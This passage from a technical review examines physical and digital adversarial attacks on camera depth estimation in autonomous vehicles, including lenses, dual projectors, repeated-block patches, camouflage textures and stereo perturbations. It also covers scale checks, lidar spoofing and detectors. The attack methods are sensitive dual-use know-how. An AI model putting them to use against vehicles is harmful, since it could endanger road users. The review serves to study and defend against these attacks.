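| Projected light, Kusakabe and colleagues | the lit object | towards the background | a stationary indoor model | a projector; the network's depth maps |
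| Scratches, *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* | one vehicle near a bright light | nearer or farther | sequences of 3 to 20 pictures | the victim's camera; a similar network |
| Extra lens, Zhou and colleagues | part or all of the view | both in theory, erratic in tests | distances of 6, 9 and 12 m | the victim's camera |

An altered vehicle or road marking can affect every car that passes it, whereas scratches and lenses affect only the car that carries them. Of these attacks, only the extra lens requires no knowledge of the network. The lens is easy to find on inspection because it sits in front of the camera, and *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* describes its prototype as noticeable.

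Physical attacks have produced structural errors in depth, and Cheng's group sustained them in real driving. None of the attacks in the table has been shown to rescale a real scene uniformly. The extra lens should come close in theory, but the whole-view tests measured only one car at a time, and the scale factors changed with distance, sometimes in the wrong direction.

Better evidence comes from the tripod photographs in Noor and Arifin's zoom test, which involved no attack. A real zoom lens changed the whole view without the blur or misalignment of an added lens. By the exponent they measured, a twofold zoom would reduce the distances estimated by Depth Anything V2 Small to about 59% of their original values. Real optics can therefore change the scale of some current models' depth estimates. Testing whether an attacker could do this with a lens stuck in front of a car's camera, and keep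 the factor equal across the picture, would require comparing complete depth maps with and without the lens.

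## Whether stereo resists attack

A stereo pair gives an attacker much less to exploit than a single image does. *Stereopagnosia* (Wong et al., AAAI 2021) begins with the argument that stereo should therefore be safe. Where both cameras see the same matt, distinctively textured surface, the two images determine its depth without any knowledge of other scenes, so a perturbation too small to see should not be able to change the depth estimate there.

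The argument depends on four conditions. The correct match must be the only good one, and it must remain the best after the attacker alters the pixels. The network must return that match. The baseline and focal length in Z = fB/d must still describe the real cameras.

For the simplest matching algorithm, which picks the shift with the smallest pixel difference, a short calculation shows when the correct match survives an attack. Suppose the pixels at the correct match are identical and those at a wrong candidate differ by D on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel in both images by up to ε can raise the difference at the correct match to 2ε and lower the other to D − 2ε. The correct match still wins if

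D > 4ε.

With ε = 0.02, D has to exceed 0.08, or about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. A number plate easily meets this condition, but a white wall does not. Plain matching should therefore resist small perturbations on textured surfaces and fail on blank ones.

### What a rescaling looks like in pixels

To make everything seem 10% farther away, an attack has to divide every disparity by 1.1, which reduces it by one eleventh. The reduction in pixels is therefore larger for near objects than for distant ones. The table gives the values for the KITTI car and compares them with the effect of subtracting 0.7 pixels from every disparity.

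| True depth | Correct disparity | Reduction for 10% more depth | Wrong by KITTI's rule? | Depth after subtracting 0.7 px everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 77.9 px | 7.1 px | yes | 5.05 m (+1%) |
| 10 m | 38.9 px | 3.5 px | yes | 10.2 m (+2%) |
| 20 m | 19.5 px | 1.8 px | no | 20.7 m (+4%) |
| 50 m | 7.8 px | 0.7 px | no | 54.9 m (+10%) |
| 80 m | 4.9 px | 0.4 px | no | 93.4 m (+17%) |

The last column corresponds to a camera turned sideways by about 0.06 degrees. This offset distorts the scene instead of rescaling it, adding 10% to the distance of a lorry 50 m away but less than 2% to that of a car 10 m away.

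KITTI's 2015 rule counts a disparity as wrong only if it is off by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5%. If a stereo system's distances are all 10% too large, its disparities are off by 9%. That error exceeds 3 pixels only where the correct disparity is above 33 pixels, which means closer than about 12 m. Beyond that, the system gets a perfect score. If the distances are only 5% too large, the disparities are off by 4.8%, and the rule counts no errors at any distance. If every distance is doubled, the rule still counts no errors beyond 65 m.

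An attacker with access to the car's software could also rescale all depths by the same factor without disturbing the matching, by replacing the right-hand picture with one taken 49 cm from the left camera instead of 54 cm. This would divide every disparity by 1.1. The network would match everything correctly, but the formula would still use the 54 cm baseline and place everything 10% too far away. The replacement would change many pixels near edges by far more than 0.02, so it falls outside the usual definition of a small perturbation.

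Lenses could have the same effect. If identical, well-centred lenses in front of both cameras shrink both pictures by a factor of 1.1, every disparity shrinks by that factor too. A lens attack on stereo is therefore possible, but stereo geometry makes it harder to carry out. With lenses of 20 cm focal length, a 2 mm sideways difference in how the two are centred would shift every disparity by roughly 6 pixels, when the correct disparity at 50 m is only 7.8 pixels.

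### Three networks on KITTI

Wong and colleagues tested whether three networks that compare the two images in different ways return the correct match under attack. PSMNet stacks the learned features of both images, and its later layers compare them. DeepPruner searches for similar patches of features, and AANet directly calculates the correlation between features at each candidate shift. The attacks increased the error relative to the distances measured by laser, but were not designed to produce a particular false scene. The table gives the share of pixels that were wrong by KITTI's rule, on 40 image pairs from the 2015 edition.

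| Network | No attack | One step, ε = 0.002 | One step, ε = 0.02 | 40 steps, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1.3% | 4.2% | 42% | about 87% |
| DeepPruner | 1.2% | 5.9% | 60% | 100% |
| PSMNet | 3.3% | 38% | 97% | 100% |

Random noise within the same bounds had almost no effect, so the networks tolerate small changes in general but not changes computed to mislead them. Altering only one of the two images was often enough to cause errors. A single-step attack on the left image alone made PSMNet's estimates wrong at 97% of pixels.

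The errors behind these percentages are large. To save computing time, Wong and colleagues shrank the pictures to about half their width, which also halved the disparities. If they applied the 3-pixel limit to the shrunken pictures, an object at 50 m counted as wrong only if the network placed it closer than 29 m or farther than about 200 m. The percentages therefore don't measure how easily an attacker could produce a controlled error of 10%.

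The smallest perturbations caused errors mostly in the sky, in foliage and on uniform surfaces, as the calculation above predicts. The larger iterative ones also changed the disparities of well-textured surfaces, where the correct match could still be found from the pixels. The outlines of cars and people often remained recognizable, but the disparities inside them were wrong. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the distinctive texture of such objects, which still lets the network find their shape. They do not report whether the disparities of the surroundings changed by the same factor.

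White regions needed much less perturbation than black ones, although both are blank. Wong and colleagues suspect that white pixels, at the top of the brightness range, already produce strong responses inside the network, so a small change has more effect, but they did not test this.

Perturbations computed for one network only partly transferred to the others. Those computed for AANet in 40 steps made 48% of PSMNet's pixels and 22% of DeepPruner's wrong. Perturbations computed for those two networks made at most 8.5% of AANet's pixels wrong. On KITTI 2012, the perturbations computed for PSMNet transferred best instead, so the ranking depends on the data as well as the network.

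Computing an iterative perturbation took about 30 seconds per image pair. Reusing a perturbation on the next pair in the recording sometimes worked, mainly on sky and vegetation, but Wong and colleagues could judge this only by eye. They considered the attacks infeasible in practice because attackers rarely have full access to a network and cars usually carry other range sensors. Some cars, however, rely on cameras alone.

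Blurring the pictures, which had weakened the rescaling attack on Monodepth2, increased the errors here. Further training on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures reduced PSMNet's wrong pixels from 97% to 2.7% under the attack it had trained on. A new one-step attack computed on the retrained network raised this to 14%. For DeepPruner, the figures after retraining were 3.3% and 21%. Errors on clean pictures rose by at most about 0.4 percentage points. Wong and colleagues attribute this small increase to the matching, which still provides the depth whatever the network learns. However, they tested the retrained networks only against one-step attacks, and iterative attacks had been stronger before retraining.

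### The same change in both pictures

Wong and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each camera, so the same spot on a car could become brighter in one picture and darker in the other, which paint cannot do. Cheng, Healey and Wu, in *Towards Adversarially Robust and Domain Generalizable Stereo Matching* (2021), therefore added the same change to both pixels of every matching pair and did not change the areas that only one camera sees. The difference at the correct match then stays at zero, so D in the calculation above has to exceed 2ε instead of 4ε.

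They also built a network that matches patches without learned features, using a much older method called the census transform. The transform compares each pixel with its neighbours and records a 1 for every neighbour at least as bright and a 0 for every darker one. Two patches match well if few of these digits differ. A perturbation can flip a digit only if the two pixels differ by less than 2ε in brightness. If both pixels appear in both pictures and the perturbation changes them the same way in each, any flipped digit flips in both and the match is unaffected. The network still uses learned features from the left picture to fill in blank and hidden areas.

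The table gives the results of 20-step attacks with ε = 0.03 on the central part of each of 200 KITTI images. A pixel counts as wrong if its disparity is off by more than 3 pixels, or by more than 1 pixel in the last column.

| Network | No attack | Same change in both pictures | Separate changes | Same change, off by more than 1 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 0.2% | 55% | 90% | 85% |
| GANet | 0.1% | 30% | 79% | 71% |
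| LEAStereo | 0.4% | 29% | 64% | 71% |
| Census network | 0.3% | 3.8% | 11% | 21% |

Requiring the same change in both pictures weakens the attack but does not come close to stopping it. The census network's much better result supports the view that learned features are the main weakness. On this view, the correct match can still be found from the pixels, but small changes grow as they pass through the network's layers until the features no longer match.

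The last column shows that a fifth of the census network's disparities were off by more than a pixel under attack, compared with 3.6% without an attack. At 50 m, a disparity one pixel too small makes an object seem 7.4 m too far away. A defence can therefore pass the 3-pixel test and still allow dangerous errors in the distance to a faraway lorry on a fast road.

This defence relies on the comparison "brighter or darker", which has no useful derivative and so gives an ordinary attack no direction in which to change a pixel. To test the defence fairly, Cheng, Healey and Wu replaced the comparison with a smooth approximation when computing their attacks. Without the approximation, a version of their network that matched by census transform alone would have seemed impossible to attack. Later attackers may find a better approximation, and *RobustSpring* (2025), a test of stereo and motion networks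 under image corruptions, warns that specialised optimisation may overcome such defences.

Retraining the three ordinary networks on attacked pictures reduced their wrong pixels under the same-change attack to between 1.4% and 2.3%, slightly better than the census network without such training. But retraining made the ordinary networks worse when the attacker placed a patch of 40 by 40 pixels in ten scenes. Wrong pixels in the whole picture rose from 4.5% to 8.6% for PSMNet and from 6.2% to 11.7% for LEAStereo, compared with 0.9% for the census network. The census network was somewhat less accurate on KITTI's official ranking, with 2.4% wrong pixels compared with LEAStereo's 1.7%.

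### Look-alikes that both cameras match wrongly

Matching by pixels fails if the scene contains a second good match, and an attacker can provide one without knowing anything about the network. Suppose two identical things stand at the same depth Z, a distance w apart sideways. If the software pairs one of them in the left picture with the other in the right, the disparity becomes f(B ± w)/Z instead of fB/Z. The computed depth is then

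Z × B/(B ± w).

The plus sign applies if the object from the left image is to the right of the other object, which makes the obstacle appear too close. The minus sign applies in the opposite case, and the obstacle then appears too far away, as long as w is smaller than the baseline.

Zhou, Yan and colleagues used this with light in *DoubleStar* (2021), three years before their lens experiments. They aimed one projector at each camera of a stereo pair. Each camera sees both projectors, but the one aimed at it looks brighter, so the software takes the brightest spot in each image to be the same object. If the projectors are 1 m apart and 15 m from the KITTI car, and their beams cross, the formula gives a false obstacle at 5.3 m. A second version of the attack uses lens flare, the greenish spots that appear when strong light reflects inside a lens. The spot is a mirror image of the projector's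 position through the centre of the picture, so the attacker can steer it by moving the projector.

Zhou and colleagues tested two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED and the Intel RealSense D415, and a DJI Phantom 4 drone. The false obstacles appeared 0.5 to 16 m from the cameras, and the attack worked from up to 15 m away at night and 8 m by day. It made the drone stop suddenly or drift away in flight. The attack needs no access to the cameras or their software, which makes it more realistic than the perturbations above. They did not test it on a car in traffic, where the attacker would have to keep both beams on the cameras as the car approached. The likely danger to a car is needless braking.

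Printed patterns can provide permanent look-alikes. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) first optimised the pixels of patches against nine stereo networks, showing the same patch to both cameras. The patches worked on the network they were optimised against but rarely on another. In at least 85% of the 72 pairings of one network with another, the second network got fewer than a tenth of the patch's pixels wrong. By contrast, *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks* (2024) reported that making the features of the two pictures disagree also fools networks the attacker has no access to. Both results can hold if transfer depends on changing each picture separately.

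They then stopped adjusting single pixels and searched about 44,000 combinations of simple properties such as shape, colour, texture and blur. A program tried combinations on a network, with only the resulting errors as feedback, and settled on a pattern within 800 trials. The patterns it found for different networks were similar. Most had many holes, nearly all repeated the same block, and nearly all were sharp. On KITTI pictures, they made the network's estimates wrong for 62 to 90% of the patch's pixels. In 60% of the pairings, a pattern found for one network made another network's estimates wrong for more than half the pixels.

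The formula explains why repetition works. The real patches consisted of blocks 10 cm wide, and the cameras on the test vehicle were 30 cm apart. Matching a block to the one beside it therefore multiplies the estimated depth by 0.75 or 1.5, at any distance. This is an error of structure because it changes the depth of the patch but not of the rest of the scene. The holes add sudden jumps in depth, which stereo networks tend to smooth over.

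On the road, the patches were about 0.8 by 1.2 m, and an unmanned vehicle drove towards them from 10 m away. The share of wrong pixels fell quickly with distance:

| Distance | Patch with optimised pixels | Patch with a searched pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 m | 44% | 91% |
| 4–6 m | 7% | 67% |
| 6–8 m | 4% | 37% |
| 8–10 m | 8% | 22% |

A car at 50 km/h needs 16 m just to brake to a stop at 6 m/s², so an effect that is strong only within 6 m comes too late to cause most collisions. The scores also don't show whether the patch seemed too near or too far. The 3-pixel rule would miss some errors at longer range. With KITTI's focal length, a mismatch by one 10 cm block shifts the disparity by less than 3 pixels beyond 24 m, although the depth is still wrong by the same factor as at closer range.

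Three matching programs that do not use neural networks also gave distorted depths on the patch, so learned features are not the only weakness. The census transform would probably not help either, because identical blocks produce identical digits. Retraining again helped mainly against patterns the networks had already seen. Those patterns caused errors in at most 5% of pixels in three retrained networks, but a new search found others that caused errors in about 30%.

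### A car painted to match its background

A pattern that covers a whole car can make the car vanish from the depth map. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, presented at AAAI 2026, call this a merging attack. Earlier textures pushed the car's estimated depth towards infinity, which left its outline visible. Zhao and colleagues instead optimise the texture so that the upper and lower parts of the car each get the average depth of the part of a surrounding strip beside them.

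During optimisation, their program draws the painted car from each camera's true position. When they instead reused the left camera's viewpoint for the right one, the texture changed the depth of only about 2% of the car's pixels, compared with 57% for the full method. Stereo does protect against patterns designed for single-camera networks. One such texture, 3D²Fool, failed to hide the car from stereo in their example pictures.

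The paper tested the texture on five stereo networks in the CARLA simulator. Between 57% and 79% of an ordinary car's pixels stood out from the background by more than a threshold of 20. With the texture, this fell to between 6% and 8%. The paper does not give a unit for the threshold, so it is hard to judge how well the car blended in.

They also fed the results into Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The car hit the painted vehicle in 62 to 76% of runs, depending on the network, and never hit an unpainted one. Two earlier patch attacks, including the one by Cheng, Healey and Wu, were designed for flat surfaces and caused collisions in 4 to 17% of runs. These collisions are stronger evidence of danger than a high pixel error, because they show that the error reached the planning software. However, the runs were simulated, and the paper does not say how many there were.

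The physical test used a 1:30 model car and two iPhones. In 300 pairs of pictures, 7 to 10% of the painted model's pixels stood out, compared with 40 to 56% without the paint. To imitate KITTI at that scale, the lenses would have to be 1.8 cm apart, but the paper does not give their actual spacing. Whether the paint would hide a full-sized car from real stereo cameras is still unknown.

The same method can make a car seem much closer than it is. Like the merging attack, it changes the estimated depth of one object but not of the street around it.

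### Attacks that aim for a chosen result

The merging attack has a target output, whereas the attacks by Wong's group only increased the error. In *A Global Adversarial Attack on Scene Flow*, a master's thesis at the University of Stuttgart, Hasenbalg (2023) notes that an attack by Berger and colleagues also did not let the attacker choose the output. Berger and colleagues optimised one tile of 64 by 64 pixels for each camera and repeated it across the whole picture. The tiles worked on all of KITTI and on other networks.

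Hasenbalg ran a targeted attack on RAFT-3D, a network that estimates scene flow, the three-dimensional motion of every point in view. RAFT-3D takes two successive pictures and a disparity map for each, which a stereo network supplies, so an attacker can alter the pictures, the disparity maps or both. The target was zero flow, meaning that nothing moves relative to the camera. Hasenbalg reports that the output approached this target while the perturbations remained hard or impossible to see.

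Zero flow would be dangerous even if every distance were correct. A lorry that the car approaches at 25 m/s would seem to stay the same distance away, so the estimated time to collision would be infinite. But the attack changes the estimated motion, and doesn't show that an attacker can set the scale of a stereo depth map.

None of these experiments tried to multiply all stereo distances by one chosen factor. The geometry suggests this is harder than rescaling a single-camera depth map. A stereo network gets each distance from a separate match, so the attacker has to shift a car at 10 m by 3.5 pixels and a lorry at 50 m by 0.7, all in the same direction and in the right proportion. Moving only the lorry is much easier, because 0.7 pixels is only a few times the ordinary matching error. Iterative attacks also moved well-textured surfaces easily, so rescaling the whole scene may be less difficult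 than the geometry suggests.

### Stereo combined with single-image depth

Some recent networks add single-image depth to stereo matching, which could help against repeated patterns. A single-image network does not compare shifts between two images, so a row of identical blocks creates no ambiguity for it, and the combined network could use its estimate to pick the plausible match among several. The combination also lets an attacker exploit the weaknesses of single-image depth.

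MonSter, a 2025 hybrid of stereo and single-image depth, was one of nine networks that Liu, Kuang and colleagues attacked, and one of two in their road tests. On KITTI, the pattern found for MonSter made 75% of the patch's pixels wrong, close to the middle of the range for all nine. The figure for Unimatch, the most resistant network, was 62%. Adding single-image depth gave MonSter no obvious protection, but one hybrid is too few to judge the approach, and nobody searched for patterns that exploit MonSter's single-image part.

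Better tools now exist for running such tests on other new stereo models. *DispBench* (2025) provides a common program for running several standard attacks and image corruptions on disparity networks. It reports that corruptions in synthetic scenes do not represent those in real ones, so a model that passes in simulation still needs testing on real images. *RobustSpring* covers corruptions but not deliberate attacks. Good results on it would be weak evidence that a model resists attack, since the networks of 2020 also tolerated random noise.

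## Checks that catch a wrong scale and checks that catch a wrong structure

A car can test its depth map against any length it already knows. The camera's height above the road is a convenient one, because it hardly changes and most pictures show some road. On the KITTI car it is 1.65 m. A point on a flat road 10 m ahead appears y = 119 pixels below the horizon, and the pinhole formula turns its predicted depth into a camera height:

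H = yZ/f = 119 × 10/721 = 1.65 m.

If an attack multiplies every distance by 1.1, the point reads 11 m and the implied camera height is 1.82 m. The actual height is still 1.65 m, so the 17 cm difference exposes the attack. Dividing every depth by 1.82/1.65 corrects the scale, and a lorry that read 55 m returns to its true 50 m.

Suppose instead that the attack removes a pedestrian 20 m ahead and fills the gap with the background. The road depths don't change, so the implied height is still 1.65 m and the test passes. A rescaling multiplies all lengths by the same factor, so checking any one of them reveals it. But a structural attack changes only some lengths, and a check finds it only if it measures one of those.

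A structural check therefore needs many more measurements. A pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall covers about 18 by 61 pixels at 20 m, or 0.24% of a KITTI image. With twelve trusted distances at random pixels, there would be a 3% chance that at least one fell on the pedestrian. A 64-beam laser scanner, which measures distance at about 5% of the pixels, would return around 55 points from the same pedestrian.

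### How well the camera's height fixes the scale

A single road point is too noisy for the height test. *Self-Supervised Scale Recovery for Monocular Depth and Egomotion Estimation* (Wagstaff and Kelly, 2020) uses a network to find the road, converts the road pixels into three-dimensional points and fits a plane to them. The distance from the camera to this plane is the estimated camera height. Dividing the known height by this estimate gives the correction factor.

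This works nearly as well as a laser scanner for setting the overall scale. *MonoPP* (Elazab, Gräber and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the video-trained version of Monodepth2. The absolute relative error on KITTI was 12.6%, compared with 11.5% when the laser's median distance set the scale. For DNet, the errors were 11.8% and 11.3%. Wagstaff and Kelly's own unscaled network did worse, with errors of 15.5% and 13.0%.

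Using the camera's height during training reduced the error to 12.3%. For security, whether the height is used during training or while driving matters more than these few percentage points. A network that learned its scale from the camera's height can still return a wrong scale under attack. The height works as a check only if the car compares it with the height implied by each new depth map.

The estimated factor also fluctuates without any attack. Wagstaff and Kelly measured it on three KITTI recordings for networks trained with known camera motion, stereo pairs or camera height. The averages lay within 2.4% of the correct value, but the factor varied from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 3 to 5%. If the fluctuations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4%, an alarm set at 10% would go off falsely in about 1.2% of pictures, or about once every eight seconds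 at ten pictures a second. It would also miss half the pictures in which an attack had added 10%.

Averaging ten pictures would reduce the standard deviation to 1.3% if their errors were independent. An alarm set at 5% would then go off falsely once every three or four hours and would catch nearly every 10% attack. But successive pictures look much alike, so their errors are probably correlated and the alarm would perform worse. An attack that added 2% would stay well below the threshold, though an error of that size led to an impact at 15 km/h in the steady-braking example.

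The known length may be uncertain. Elazab and colleagues use a height of 1.65 m for the KITTI camera, while Wagstaff and Kelly use 1.70 m. This 3% difference changes every corrected distance by the same proportion.

### Other lengths a car can trust

Wheel sensors measure how far the car travels. If the car moves 25 m towards a stationary lorry and the predicted distance falls by 27.5 m, the depth map's scale is 10% too large. The software can repeat this comparison for each stationary object it tracks, which can also reveal a scale error that affects only one object. It cannot make the comparison for a pedestrian who is missing from every depth map.

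*Camera Height Doesn't Change* (Kinoshita and Nishino, 2023) gets scale from the sizes of other cars. During training, its method estimates those sizes in a video, uses them to calculate the camera's height, and requires that height to stay the same throughout the video. Elazab and colleagues list its error on KITTI as 10.8%, close to the 10.7% for their own method.

| Reference | What it measures | How often | What it misses |
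|---|---|---|---|
| Camera height | distance from camera to road | every picture with enough visible road | errors that leave the road intact |
| Sizes of cars | familiar widths and heights | pictures that contain cars | unusual vehicles; errors elsewhere |
| Wheel speed | distance travelled | continuously, while the car moves | missing objects; all errors at a standstill |
| Inertial sensors | rotation and changes of speed | typically hundreds of times a second | scale at a steady speed on a straight road |
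| Lidar | distances to individual points | about ten scans a second on the KITTI car | objects between the beams or out of range |
| Radar | distance and relative speed of a few reflections | several times a second | outlines and many small objects |
| Stereo pair | disparity, with the baseline as the known length | every pair of pictures | errors on blank surfaces; attacks on both cameras |
| Successive frames | whether the scene moves consistently | every new picture | a constant factor; an object missing from all frames |

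Checking whether depth maps agree between frames can expose a scale factor that changes suddenly, or a pedestrian who appears in one depth map and not the next. It cannot show whether the scale is right, because a larger scene filmed by a proportionally faster camera produces the same images.

### Errors after rescaling

*Zero-Shot Metric Depth Estimation via Monocular Visual-Inertial Rescaling for Autonomous Aerial Navigation* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) corrects the scale of depth estimates on a drone with one camera and inertial sensors. The program tracks distinctive corners from frame to frame and combines their movement with the measured acceleration and rotation to find each corner's distance in metres. With at least ten such corners, it can fit a curve that converts Depth Anything V2's relative output into metres.

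In three simulated environments, the average error was 18.5%, compared with 9.6% when the program used the true distances at the same pixels, so about half of the error came from the reference points. The error was 26.4% outdoors, among trees and pillars, and about 13% in a mine and a sewer. Yang and colleagues divide each error by the predicted depth instead of the true one, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for KITTI. The real drone produced 15 depth maps a second and avoided the pillars in both of its test flights through a dusty tunnel.

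They expect the method to perform worse in open scenes with much sky, when a prominent foreground object suddenly leaves the view, and at distances outside the range of the tracked points. A motorway has plenty of sky and distant traffic. The tracked points also come from the same camera as the depth map, so an attack on the image could affect both.

*Learning Image-Adaptive Scale Fields for Metric Depth Recovery* deals with a scale factor that varies across the image. The method starts from a few anchors, which are pixels with a known distance. A second network uses the picture and its depth map to produce several patterns E₁, E₂, … over the image, and the corrected depth at each pixel is

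network depth × exp(w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + …).

A least-squares fit sets the weights w so that the corrected depths match the anchors as closely as possible. One pattern can represent a uniform change of scale, and the others let the scale factor vary with the image content.

On KITTI, with 10 to 15 anchors, a single scale factor and constant left an error of 31% for Depth Anything 3 and 17% for MiDaS, an older network. Eight patterns reduced the errors to 15% and 13%. With more than 500 anchors, a single scale factor and constant still left errors of 20% and 16%, which means that much of the ordinary error was not a uniform scale error.

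With one known distance as an anchor, errors averaged 18% for Depth Anything 3 and 16% for MiDaS across KITTI and two other datasets. With nine anchors, the errors fell to 10% and 9%. One anchor can therefore fix the overall scale, while further anchors mainly correct the variation across the image.

These studies aimed at accuracy, and none tested its correction against an attacker. The anchors were clean samples of the reference depths. An attack that changed the image could also change the patterns, and the fit would apply a correct measurement to the wrong pixels.

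### When the correction makes things worse

Suppose an attack multiplies only the road's depths by 0.9. The implied camera height falls from 1.65 m to 1.49 m, and the alarm is justified. But if a program responds by rescaling the whole depth map to restore the height to 1.65 m, it moves a lorry from a correct 50 m to 55.6 m, a dangerous error that the attack itself did not cause. Attacks on the road alone are plausible, because Wong's group rescaled road surfaces separately in experiments on Monodepth2.

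Wagstaff and Kelly had the opposite problem during training. When they penalised only the difference between estimated and known height, the network lowered the road but left the rest of the scene at its old scale, so the height was right and other distances were still wrong. They solved this by calculating the correction factor from the road and training the network to apply it to every pixel.

A second known length elsewhere in the scene distinguishes a wrong scale from a wrong structure. If the road gives a factor of 0.9 and a laser point on the lorry gives 1.0, no single factor can correct the whole depth map.

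The same comparison helps when the factor changes gradually. In the earlier example of a wall 20 m away, the factor rose from 1.05 on the left to 1.55 on the right. A height measured in the middle of the road would give a factor of about 1.3. After correction by that factor, the wall would still appear to run from about 16 m away on the left to 24 m on the right. Two known distances, one on each side, would reveal the slant.

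### Why a lens can pass the height test

An extra lens that shrinks the whole view by a factor of 1.2 could make a network place everything 1.2 times too far away. The height test would miss it. The road point 10 m ahead moves from 119 to 99 pixels below the horizon, and its predicted depth rises to 12 m, so the implied height is

99 × 12/721 = 1.65 m.

Such a lens stretches the reconstructed street only along the viewing axis, so the sizes of other cars' rear ends would also pass the test.

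A height-based correction can even introduce the error when the lens doesn't affect the network's depth estimates. If the network still returned the correct 10 m, the height formula would give 99 × 10/721 = 1.37 m because it uses the outdated focal length. The program would then multiply every depth by 1.2 and place a lorry at 60 m instead of 50 m.

A length along the viewing axis, such as the distance travelled, exposes the lens. Suppose a point on a stationary lorry lies u₁ pixels from the centre of the picture, and u₂ pixels after the car has driven a distance T straight towards it. The original distance is

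Z = T × u₂/(u₂ − u₁).

An edge 1.25 m to the side of the camera's axis and 50 m away moves from 18 to 36 pixels off the image centre as the car drives 25 m towards it. Through the lens, it moves from 15 to 30 pixels. Both pairs give a starting distance of 50 m because the magnification cancels, which shows that the depth map's 60 m is wrong. This calculation assumes that the lens is centred and the car doesn't turn.

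### False alarms from loads, hills and braking

Passengers and luggage can lower the camera. If it sits 5 cm below its stored height of 1.65 m, a correct depth map implies a height of 1.60 m, and the correction makes every distance 3% too large. The software needs a current measurement of the suspension to avoid this error.

A dip in the front of the car affects a simple height test more strongly. If the test assumes a fixed horizon row, one degree of dip under braking makes the road point 10 m ahead appear 106 pixels below that row instead of 119. The implied camera height falls to 1.48 m, and the resulting correction increases a lorry's estimated distance from 50 to 56 m while the car is braking for it. Fitting a plane to the road largely avoids the problem, because the plane tilts but its distance from the camera stays the same.

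Even a fitted plane can give the wrong camera height on hills. Suppose a road is level for 10 m and then rises 2 m in every 100 m. A plane fitted only to the rising part passes 0.2 m below the road under the car, so the camera seems to be 1.85 m high and the scale seems 12% too large. *The Earth ain't Flat* (2018) uses separate local planes for steep and graded roads. The height test would need the patch of road nearest the car, which another vehicle may hide in heavy traffic.

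Later methods still have these problems. *Gamma-from-Mono* (2025) describes ground-plane methods as sensitive to calibration and to the shape of the scene. *Cross-Vehicle 3D Geometric Consistency for Self-Supervised Surround Depth Estimation on Articulated Vehicles* (2026) notes that finding the road from estimated depths can be unstable early in training, when those depths are inaccurate. An attack that distorts the depths could cause a similar failure while the vehicle is driving. Elazab and colleagues leave road slopes and a continuously updated camera position to future work.

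### Attacks on the sensor that supplies the reference

Lidar distances have no scale ambiguity, but an attacker can falsify them. The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an attack that replays a scanner's light pulses to make real objects seem nearer or farther away. It also reports that a specially shaped object on a vehicle's roof hid the whole vehicle from lidar perception with an 80% success rate.

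*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) simulated fake lidar returns with 10 to 200 points in the pattern of a partly hidden vehicle. It reports high success rates against lidar-only detectors when the fake vehicle was close in front.

Such an attack would barely move the median ratio between predicted and measured depth, because if the scanner covers 5% of a KITTI picture, it supplies about 23,000 distances, and only 200 would be false. But those 200 points can form a convincing false vehicle, with more points than the pedestrian at 20 m, so the structural check is much easier to mislead than the scale check.

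### Comparing sensors and frames

In *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) propose a detector that compares two disparity maps, using the distribution of their differences over the whole image. One map comes from PSMNet, the stereo network described earlier, and the other from lidar distances or a third camera. They tested the detector on KITTI data with simulated laser glare in camera images and false obstacles in lidar data. An unprotected lidar-based program detected the false signals as obstacles in 986 of 1,000 cases.

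Their glare spots are much larger than many structural errors. The smallest has a radius of 187 pixels and covers about 24% of the picture if it lies fully inside. That is a hundred times the area of the pedestrian at 20 m, so a distribution over the whole picture could reveal the spot but miss the pedestrian. A comparison within small regions would be more sensitive, but ordinary matching errors would also be more likely to cause an alarm.

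Uniform rescaling would produce a different pattern, changing every disparity by the same percentage. The detector could look for this pattern throughout the scene, even where each difference is small.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) compares new lidar detections with the positions predicted from objects' earlier motion. Its prototype detected more than 98% of attacks, with a recall of 91% for false cars, and ran 41 times a second. At that speed, even one false alarm per thousand checks would interrupt the car about every 24 seconds. The method detects objects that appear without a plausible history, so an object that fades in gradually or moves realistically should be harder to reject.

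*MirrorGuard* (2026), a defence against mirrors that create phantom objects in lidar data, bases one alarm threshold on little data. It sets the threshold at twice the highest score of any genuine object in an initial period without an attack. The simulated drive supplied 25 suitable objects, but the recording with a real sensor supplied only two. If 25 independent objects cause no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level, and with two objects it could be as high as 78%. Doubling the highest score makes false alarms less likely, but measuring their rate would require longer drives.

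There is less work on detecting attacks on camera depth. In 2024, *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* named adversarial training by Cheng and colleagues as the only known defence for single-camera depth networks. Nobody appears to have published detection and false-alarm rates for a uniform rescaling of a car's depth map.

### Whether other range sensors make camera attacks harmless

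A camera attack does not alter the distances that a car measures with lidar or radar. Zhou and colleagues, who developed the lens attack, accept that these sensors can defeat it, but add that it could still reduce accuracy if the software continues to use depth from the single camera. The protection therefore depends on how the software combines the sensors, a point that the survey *SoK* (2026) also makes.

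Experiments support this qualification. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five programs that combine camera and radar data, three for depth and two for object detection. They used nuScenes recordings and altered the data from one type of sensor at a time. The eight camera attacks included blur, simulated camera shake and an extra lens, and the three radar attacks changed the radar points.

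Even moderate changes to the camera images substantially degraded both depth and detection, although the radar data were correct. Changes to the radar had smaller effects. Zhou and Wu's group attributes this difference to the programs' strong dependence on detailed image features, with radar adding only sparse points. The attacks aimed to increase the total error, not to produce a particular scale or structure. The results show that a correct distance sensor doesn't guarantee a correct combined depth map, but not how often a 10% rescaling would survive in that map.

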